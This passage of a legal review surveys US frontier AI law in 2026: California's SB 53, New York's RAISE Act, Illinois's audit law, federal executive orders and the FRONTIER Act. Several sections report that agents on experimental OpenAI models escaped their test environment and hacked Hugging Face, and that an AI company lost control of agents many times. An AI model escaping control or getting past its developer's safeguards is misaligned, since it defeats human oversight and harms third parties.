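According to SB 53's findings, the major companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Under the statute, a system card or model card, the technical document that usually accompanies a release, counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Publishing a framework does not show that a company is following it, and compliance is harder for the state to check than publication.

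SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when agents running on experimental models that OpenAI was testing escaped the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

That conclusion is understandable given the definitions. There were no reports of deaths or injuries, and no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The remaining ground is deception of the developer, which requires no actual harm. The agents had got past OpenAI's controls, but the state would have needed to show that they did so by deceiving OpenAI, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about the last point, given that hundreds of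 agents took part. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI proposed defining these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The changes would fix the problem with half-trained models and would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack. They would not cover an agent that damaged only its own developer's systems.

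The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, and no amendment to SB 53 appears to have passed in 2026. The legislature did pass two laws on AI auditing, which Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. These laws do not change SB 53's thresholds, but they could affect whom a developer can hire to check its compliance.

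Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation into the hack, and he served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53's penalty section. The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing, misled the public about its precautions and broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered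 changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants the court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

Some of these allegations resemble violations of SB 53, which penalises a large developer for breaking its published framework or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Whether they would support a penalty depends partly on whether the policies at issue are part of that framework. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53, so its unclear definitions remain untested.

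In November, four private advocacy organisations also used the older law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over cyberattacks and other incidents in which AI models acted without human control (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Neither the Unfair Competition Law nor the law of public nuisance has a compute threshold, so a developer that stays below 10^26 operations can still face such a suit.

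## New York, Illinois and other states

New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws modelled on California's SB 53, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. They keep California's threshold of 10^26 operations but require registration with the state and faster incident reports. Illinois also requires yearly outside audits. New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, originally differed considerably from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version in December 2025 and its replacement in March 2026, so legal commentary written between those dates is now largely out of date.

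### The RAISE Act as passed and signed

The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The cost counted only the final training run, priced at average published US cloud rates when training began, so a company could not bring a model under the threshold by owning its chips or negotiating a discount.

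The bill also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model was covered if the compute used to make it cost more than $5 million, however few operations it took. This addressed a weakness of counting operations, since a distilled model can have much of the ability of a model that took far more compute to train.

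However, the duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A small company that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have made a frontier model but would have had no duties. The distillation clause mainly prevented the biggest developers from excluding their cheaper models from the rules.

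Large developers would have had to publish a safety protocol and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They would also have been barred from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

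Hochul signed this text on 19 December 2025. Some accounts give another date, but the legislative record reproduced by PolicyRisk is more authoritative and matches the sponsor's announcement that day, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass a second bill, known as a chapter amendment, to change it. Hochul did this with RAISE, so the text she signed contained none of the changes she had negotiated. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

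### How the summaries went wrong

Lawyers writing about the RAISE Act in January 2026 had to choose between describing the current law and the version the governor had promised. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) openly describes the promised version, with a $500 million revenue test and a start date of 1 January 2027, neither of which was law yet. In *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*, Palfreyman (2026) told companies to prepare for the law to take effect in 2026. That date was correct when he wrote on 28 January but no longer correct two months later.

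Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one.

The December text was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law, but the amendment postponing it to 2027 came eight days later. Read literally, the original act was in force for those eight days, including its $30 million penalties and its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Nobody appears to have tried to enforce it, and a court might have been reluctant to do so. But a developer who had relied on the promised 2027 date would have had no statute to cite.

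Some errors were unrelated to the amendment. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives an effective date of 1 July 2027, which is in neither version. The automated summary in BillTrack50's *NY S06953* describes the original threshold as 10^26 operations or $100 million, but the text required both. On 30 April 2026, a month after the repeal, the index in Public.Law's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still listed the old sections. The safest source is the codified article on the New York State Senate's own site, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

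### What New York requires from January 2027

The amended text, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), takes most of its definitions from California, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". It drops the cost test and the distillation clause, so a distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if it passes 10^26 operations itself.

New York requires the same transparency reports, frameworks and summaries of internal risk as California, and again only large developers must produce the frameworks and summaries. But in New York the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each of ten subjects, while in California it must describe only how the company "approaches" them. This gives New York a somewhat better argument against a vague framework.

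New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer decides that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose engineers see on Monday morning that a model they had lost control of has injured someone, and a review committee confirms it on Friday. The company could argue that the "or" gives it until the following Monday, but it would be much safer to report by Thursday morning. New York also has the same 24-hour rule as California for imminent danger.

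The definition of an incident is narrower than it was in December. The original covered theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request, provided the event gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The governor wanted a more specific law, and the amended text uses California's four events instead. It would probably not require a report of the Hugging Face hack, the best-known AI incident of the year, which California decided was not reportable under SB 53. The December text would have been far more likely to require one.

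Unlike California, New York has also created a regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that it had its first full-time employee by 21 September. Governor Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The office's powers easily cover more reporting, but a kill switch rule is harder to justify because nothing in the act requires a developer to be able to shut a model down. A company would have good grounds to challenge a rule that did.

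Large frontier developers must register before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part and even if the model is only for internal use. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reported that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. A privately held company has to name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it or did in the past five years, which for a young AI company could include most of its early investors. It must renew the filing at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file or to correct false information is $1,000 a day.

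Because of a drafting error, the subsection on those daily fines applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act does not define. A court would most likely read the term to mean a large frontier developer's frontier model, since only those developers have to register.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from large frontier developers. Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

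Three other differences from California could affect a particular company:

- The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.
- It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, and Empire AI, a research computing consortium.
- It has no whistleblower section, so employees have to rely on New York's general employment law.

Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, but the office may pass them to other government bodies. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could share them through an existing platform for financial regulators. If that happens, officials in other states would probably read the reports that companies file in New York.

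### Illinois and mandatory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July, but WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) had already reported the signing on the afternoon of the 6th.

The enacted Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same threshold, revenue test and four kinds of critical safety incident as the California and New York laws, but a slightly different definition of a frontier developer. The California and New York definitions depend on whether "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The Illinois definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those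 specifications count the original training run.

This matters for companies that fine-tune open-weight models. Suppose a bank with $2 billion in revenue downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations. If the original developer's operations count, the bank is a large frontier developer and must register, publish a framework and pay for yearly audits. The better reading is still that only the bank's own operations count, because the legislature was plainly aiming at AI laboratories. But the Illinois wording supports this reading less clearly than California's does, so a large company in the bank's position should get legal advice before January.

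The main novelty in Illinois's law is its audit requirement, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may keep them on its premises and restrict note-taking.

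The auditor then reports any material deviations and whether the company has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

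An auditor with full access could catch a company that publishes one policy and follows another. State officials would struggle to detect this from published documents. The audit does not have to establish whether the company's models are safe, and a company that commits to little in its framework can pass by doing little. The audit also does not have to cover the sections on incident reporting and whistleblowers, where a company has the most reason to hide a failure.

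The rest of the act is close to New York's. Developers must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it has occurred. Penalties are the same as in New York and again apply only to large developers. Registration is yearly.

Illinois protects whistleblowers better than the frontier laws of California and New York do. Like California, it has special rules for employees who work on safety incidents, and it also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith. Cities and counties in Illinois cannot add their own rules for frontier models. A developer can follow a federal standard in place of the whole act if the standard is at least as strict on incident reporting, is broadly equivalent on managing risk, and requires comparable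 audits. California and New York allow this only for incident reports.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) correctly lists the framework and the audits as the duties that start in 2028. The rules on transparency reports, incident reports, risk summaries, registration and whistleblowers have no separate start date, so they apply from 1 January 2027. In the first year, a large developer's transparency report must therefore summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though most large developers will already have one because of California's law.

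Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because the largest developers operate in all three states. That is about right for the content of a framework, but a company still has to file separately in each state and should plan around the 72-hour deadline.

### Spending tests and the pending bills

Michigan's HB 4668 would use spending on computing as its threshold rather than the number of operations. It would cover a developer that has trained a foundation model with at least $5 million of computing power at market prices, according to the Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025). The developer must also have spent more than $100 million on computing for such models in the past 12 months, according to BillTrack50's summary.

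Spending is easier for a finance department to calculate than operations, and it better indicates who can afford to comply. But whether a training run meets a spending test depends on the price of computing. The earlier example of a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, on 30,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed, takes about 67 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $135 million and would have met New York's original test, but at $1.40 it costs about $94 million and would not have. Michigan's $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations at the higher price and 6.4 × 10^24 at the lower one. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed spending test exempts more capable models unless the legislature keeps lowering the figure.

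The revenue test that New York adopted instead can exclude companies that spend heavily on training but earn little. A start-up that has raised billions, spends $300 million on training and earns $50 million a year would have been a large developer under the December text. Under the amended text, it would have only the basic duties and would not be subject to the act's penalties. If the aim is to cover whoever is building the most powerful models, spending is a better measure than revenue, and a legislature could cover models that meet either a spending threshold or an operations threshold.

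Michigan's HB 4668 was in a House committee on 19 March 2026, according to LegiList's *HB 4668*. It will lapse if it does not pass by the end of 2026, when the state's two-year session ends. Massachusetts S. 2630, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, was still pending in June. Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier AI law, and counsel may want to check whether a fourth has followed, especially once legislatures return in January.

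The enacted laws compare as follows, with the replaced version of RAISE included because many summaries still describe it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as signed | New York RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
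| Who owes the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
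| Outside audits | None | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Registration | None | None | At least every two years | At least yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 19 March 2026 by its own terms; since replaced | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

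## Federal law since 2025: voluntary testing, preemption and the bills in Congress

As of December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to report a training run, test a model or publish a safety plan because the run crossed a compute threshold. Since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the federal government has asked developers to volunteer their models for testing and has tried to stop states from regulating them. By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but none of those on frontier developers has become law.

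Other federal law still applies to developers. Export rules and the Treasury's investment rule are mandatory, and both use computing power as a criterion. The criminal laws on hacking and fraud have no compute threshold, and neither does the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on deceptive business practices. A company that lies to customers about its safety testing can violate that ban with a model of any size.

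### Voluntary access before release

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine "covered frontier models" before release.

The order identifies these models by a classified test of their cyber abilities, not by compute, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could therefore be covered if it is very good at breaking into computers, while a model trained with ten times as many might not be. The test measures danger more directly than compute does, at least for cyberattacks, but its result is much harder to predict, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts but cannot run a classified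 test on its own. To address this, the order lets developers ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.

If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and the developer and the government can choose those partners together. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If partners receive a model on 1 March and the public on 1 April, the government's access could begin as early as 30 January.

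A developer can decline all of this without breaking the law. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. That clause does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models. Companies cannot sue to enforce any part of the order, including the 30-day limit and the promised confidentiality. A developer that wants either could seek it in a signed agreement.

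*New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, notes that the 30-day period replaced an earlier plan for 90 days. It argues that taking part may become close to mandatory in practice, because refusing could invite national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. That seems likely for companies that sell to the government, but the pressure is weaker on those that don't, and no company faces a fine for refusing.

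The testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, are separate from the June order, which does not mention CAISI and leaves the decision on covered models to the NSA. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. They give it access to new models before and after release. No law sets an amount of compute above which a developer must sign an agreement, so a company without one could train a model with 10^27 operations and have no obligations to CAISI. A company that has signed should check what it must hand over and what the testers may publish.

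### What the "Super Intelligence" order changes

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order has almost no effect on developers. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term takes the definition federal law already gives to AI, and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt.

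The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. Only Congress can change the statutory definition, but a change could eventually affect other legislation that borrows it, including the main House bill on frontier AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, so searches for new federal rules need both terms.

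The White House announced an accord with AI companies on the same day. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with the companies instead of regulating them. The accord imposes no duties on companies that did not sign it.

### The order against state AI laws

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. A federal ceiling stops states from demanding more than the federal rule does, while a floor displaces only weaker state rules. The administration wants a ceiling. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 December 2025, calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directs agencies to act against state laws until Congress passes such a standard.

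A president cannot repeal a state statute. The Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress, and rules that agencies make under powers Congress gave them override conflicting state law, but an order that merely states a president's policy does not. The December order reflects this limit, since it calls for legislation and otherwise relies on courts, grants and agencies.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the position of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that has contested every federal preemption move since the order. The group is right that a president acting alone cannot displace state law, but its claim about agencies is too broad, because an agency rule can do so if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. The administration has difficulty finding an agency with such power over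 frontier models.

The order tries five routes:

- **Lawsuits.** The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws, including those it thinks should go to the task force.
- **Money.** States with laws on that list are to lose access to some federal broadband funding, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Agencies must also consider whether they can make other discretionary grants depend on a state not passing such laws, or agreeing not to enforce them while it receives the money.
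- **A federal disclosure standard.** The Federal Communications Commission must consider adopting a reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- **A policy statement.** The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive practices displaces state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.
- **Legislation.** Two White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress.

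A lawsuit is the most serious threat to the state frontier laws. The order suggests arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce beyond the state's borders. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were outside the state. A free speech argument may be stronger. The order tells Commerce to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the California, New York and Illinois laws consist largely of disclosure duties. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A state could reply that a report on a product's dangers is closer to ordinary safety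 information. A ruling against the states on free speech grounds would also endanger the federal bills, which require very similar reports.

The other routes look weaker. The Federal Communications Commission regulates communications by wire and radio, and its power over how companies train models is doubtful. The Federal Trade Commission's statement would be guidance, and the frontier laws do not require anyone to alter a model's outputs. The funding conditions could work politically, but they leave the statute in place. If California agreed not to enforce SB 53 for two years in return for a grant, a developer that stopped complying would still face legal risk, because employees could sue over retaliation and the state might later pursue violations from those two years.

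The order's exemptions limit only what the advisers may propose to Congress. They cover state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data-centre infrastructure, and on the state's own purchase and use of AI, and can extend to other subjects. The task force can still challenge a law on any of these subjects. A compute threshold alone would not bring SB 53 under the infrastructure exemption, because SB 53 regulates models and their developers.

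As of November 2026, California and New York were still administering their frontier laws despite the order. Counsel should nonetheless search the federal court dockets for a task force suit shortly before relying on any state law, or on its absence.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft in early June 2026. It would have preempted state AI laws for three years and written existing federal programmes into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). The draft, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), already included licensed private organisations that would audit frontier developers. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026)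 reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On 23 July the two introduced a bill devoted to frontier models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and shows that it was referred to two House committees. The sponsors' text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would be the most demanding American law on frontier developers so far and would stop the states from making their own.

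The bill keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. The sponsors' text misprints the number as 10 × 26, or 260 operations, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that they meant 10^26. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold by regulation and would have to consider doing so at least every two years. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

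The Under Secretary could not lower the threshold, even though the bill tells the Under Secretary to set it so that it covers the models that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. Such algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

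Above the threshold, a developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI over the previous 36 months. Both figures include its affiliates and are checked every month. A developer enters a higher tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | Any | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
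| AI development spending over 36 months | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties added at this tier | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risk from internal use | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

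These tests would cover some companies that the state laws do not. A start-up that spends $300 million a year on training and earns $50 million in revenue falls far below the states' $500 million revenue test. Over three years it would have $150 million in revenue and $900 million in training costs, and spending on security and evaluation, which also counts, could easily bring its costs above $1 billion. A laboratory that spent $5 billion before earning any revenue would still fall outside the higher tiers.

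The bill's definition of a developer leaves the same doubt about fine-tuning as Illinois's, but the spending test makes this less serious. A bank that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model for a few million dollars might have to produce a transparency report, but it would not have to pay for audits. The definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading a company that owns a developer directly is not its affiliate, and the owner's revenue would not count.

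Incident reporting would be much broader than under state laws. A developer would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face hack would probably have been reportable if the models involved had passed 10^26 operations.

Penalties would be heavier too. Every frontier developer, including the smallest, could owe up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count separately, so a document that was 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. California's law leaves open whether each day counts separately.

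### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

The yearly audit for large developers is similar to the one in Illinois and checks whether the company followed its own framework. Licensed verifiers for very large developers would have the harder task of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. No American state law on frontier models contains such a test.

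The standard is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to weigh benefits such as faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Under the bill, each verifier proposes its own methods when it applies for a licence, and the Under Secretary has to find them adequate.

If a verifier delivers a report on 1 March that recommends better protection for a model's weights, the developer has until 15 March to describe what it will do. The verifier then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer must send the government a report with that opinion by 31 March. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. The bill penalises developers for refusing access or missing these steps, but not directly for having inadequate precautions. It leaves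 regulations to determine when corrective action becomes mandatory.

A verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The immunity would make it easier to recruit verifiers, who might otherwise face ruinous claims, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful. Their main remaining reason would be the risk of losing their licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if models they had verified proved inadequately protected and they had not warned of the problem.

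If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model, whatever the frontier developer's revenue. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and in urgent cases the Secretary could issue one without warning. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, but courts could review it only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. Final orders would last 90 days and be renewable on new findings. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

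An order would normally also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so it could affect a small company that had built its product on a suspended model, particularly if the company knew of the order and worked with the original developer.

Developers would benefit in return, because the emergency procedure would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who cited another reason, such as export control, could still argue that this limit did not apply.

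### How far the bill would displace state law

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The preemption would have no expiry date. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

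The word "new" makes this less certain than the summary suggests. It could mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, or obligations that a state creates after the Act passes. Under the second reading, the Act would not preempt SB 53, though its sponsors plainly want it to. A court would probably consider their purpose, but it would start from the text. Congress could avoid the lawsuit by deleting the word.

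The federal duties start at 10^26 operations, but the ban on state laws protects anyone who builds an AI model, however little compute they use. A state could not require incident reports from a developer at 5 × 10^25 operations, even though the federal duties would not apply to that developer. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, a developer at 5 × 10^26 would no longer have federal duties, and the ban would still protect it from state ones.

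The bill's timing creates another gap. The preemption section has no delayed start, so it would apply the day the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. The verification deadline would come later still, a year after the first verifier with spare capacity gets its licence. If state framework duties ended at once, nothing would require a company to follow a safety framework in the meantime. An amendment could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

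States would keep some power. Their attorneys general could sign up to receive federal incident reports and sue developers for violating the federal Act. General laws that do not single out AI developers would remain, so California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law. States could also still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The bill has no section on whistleblowers, and state protections for employees would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas.

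### Other proposals

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Its sponsors, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, want developers to put models above that threshold through a federal testing programme before release.

More proposals followed the FRONTIER Act in the autumn of 2026. The press reported a Senate draft in September, and a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress became public in October. Revisions from Trahan and an outline for a SAFE AI Act came in November. Drafts and outlines can change without a vote, so before treating any of them as a forecast, counsel should check whether the latest text contains a compute threshold, who may change that threshold, and whether the preemption clause sets a ceiling or a floor.

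### One national rule or stronger state laws

Supporters of a single rule argue that a model is the same product in every state. The December order warns of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that would burden start-ups most. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas makes a similar case, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that the FRONTIER Act aims to avoid a patchwork. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that no state can match, and only it can negotiate common rules with other countries.

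The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. The three state laws are very similar, and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues. Filing three similar reports would inconvenience such a company but hardly threaten it. The argument would be stronger if many more states passed laws with different thresholds or conflicting requirements.

One argument for allowing stronger state laws is that the states legislated while Congress did not, and the House bill borrows heavily from what they wrote. A federal ceiling would end the states' experiments and prevent them from adopting stronger rules if an accident showed that the federal rule was too weak. Some developers share part of this concern. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called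 an earlier proposal for ten years of preemption "too blunt" while urging Congress to require developers to disclose their testing.

A federal floor would set minimum duties nationwide and still let Illinois or California require more, though it would create some duplicate paperwork. A federal ceiling, which would bar states from requiring more, is easier to defend when the federal rule is at least as strong as the laws it replaces. Much of the FRONTIER Act meets that condition for developers above 10^26 operations, but the Act does not meet it for developers below that threshold or during the first year.

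None of this is likely to be settled soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and H.R. 9925 and all other pending bills will lapse then unless passed. Sponsors can reintroduce the text in the next Congress, but it will need a new number and start again in committee. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects November's midterm elections not to end the patchwork of state laws, but thinks they could bring a federal standard. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, before the current Congress ends, so developers need to prepare for them now.

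## The AI Diffusion Rule: an export control on model weights that was never enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, is the closest the United States has come to licensing AI models by training compute. It required a licence to send abroad the weights of the closed models trained with the most compute. The rule stayed in the regulations for 22 months, and BIS never enforced it. It still matters to any company that moved weights or chips during those months, because the government can sometimes penalise violations of a rule after removing it.

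### What needed a licence

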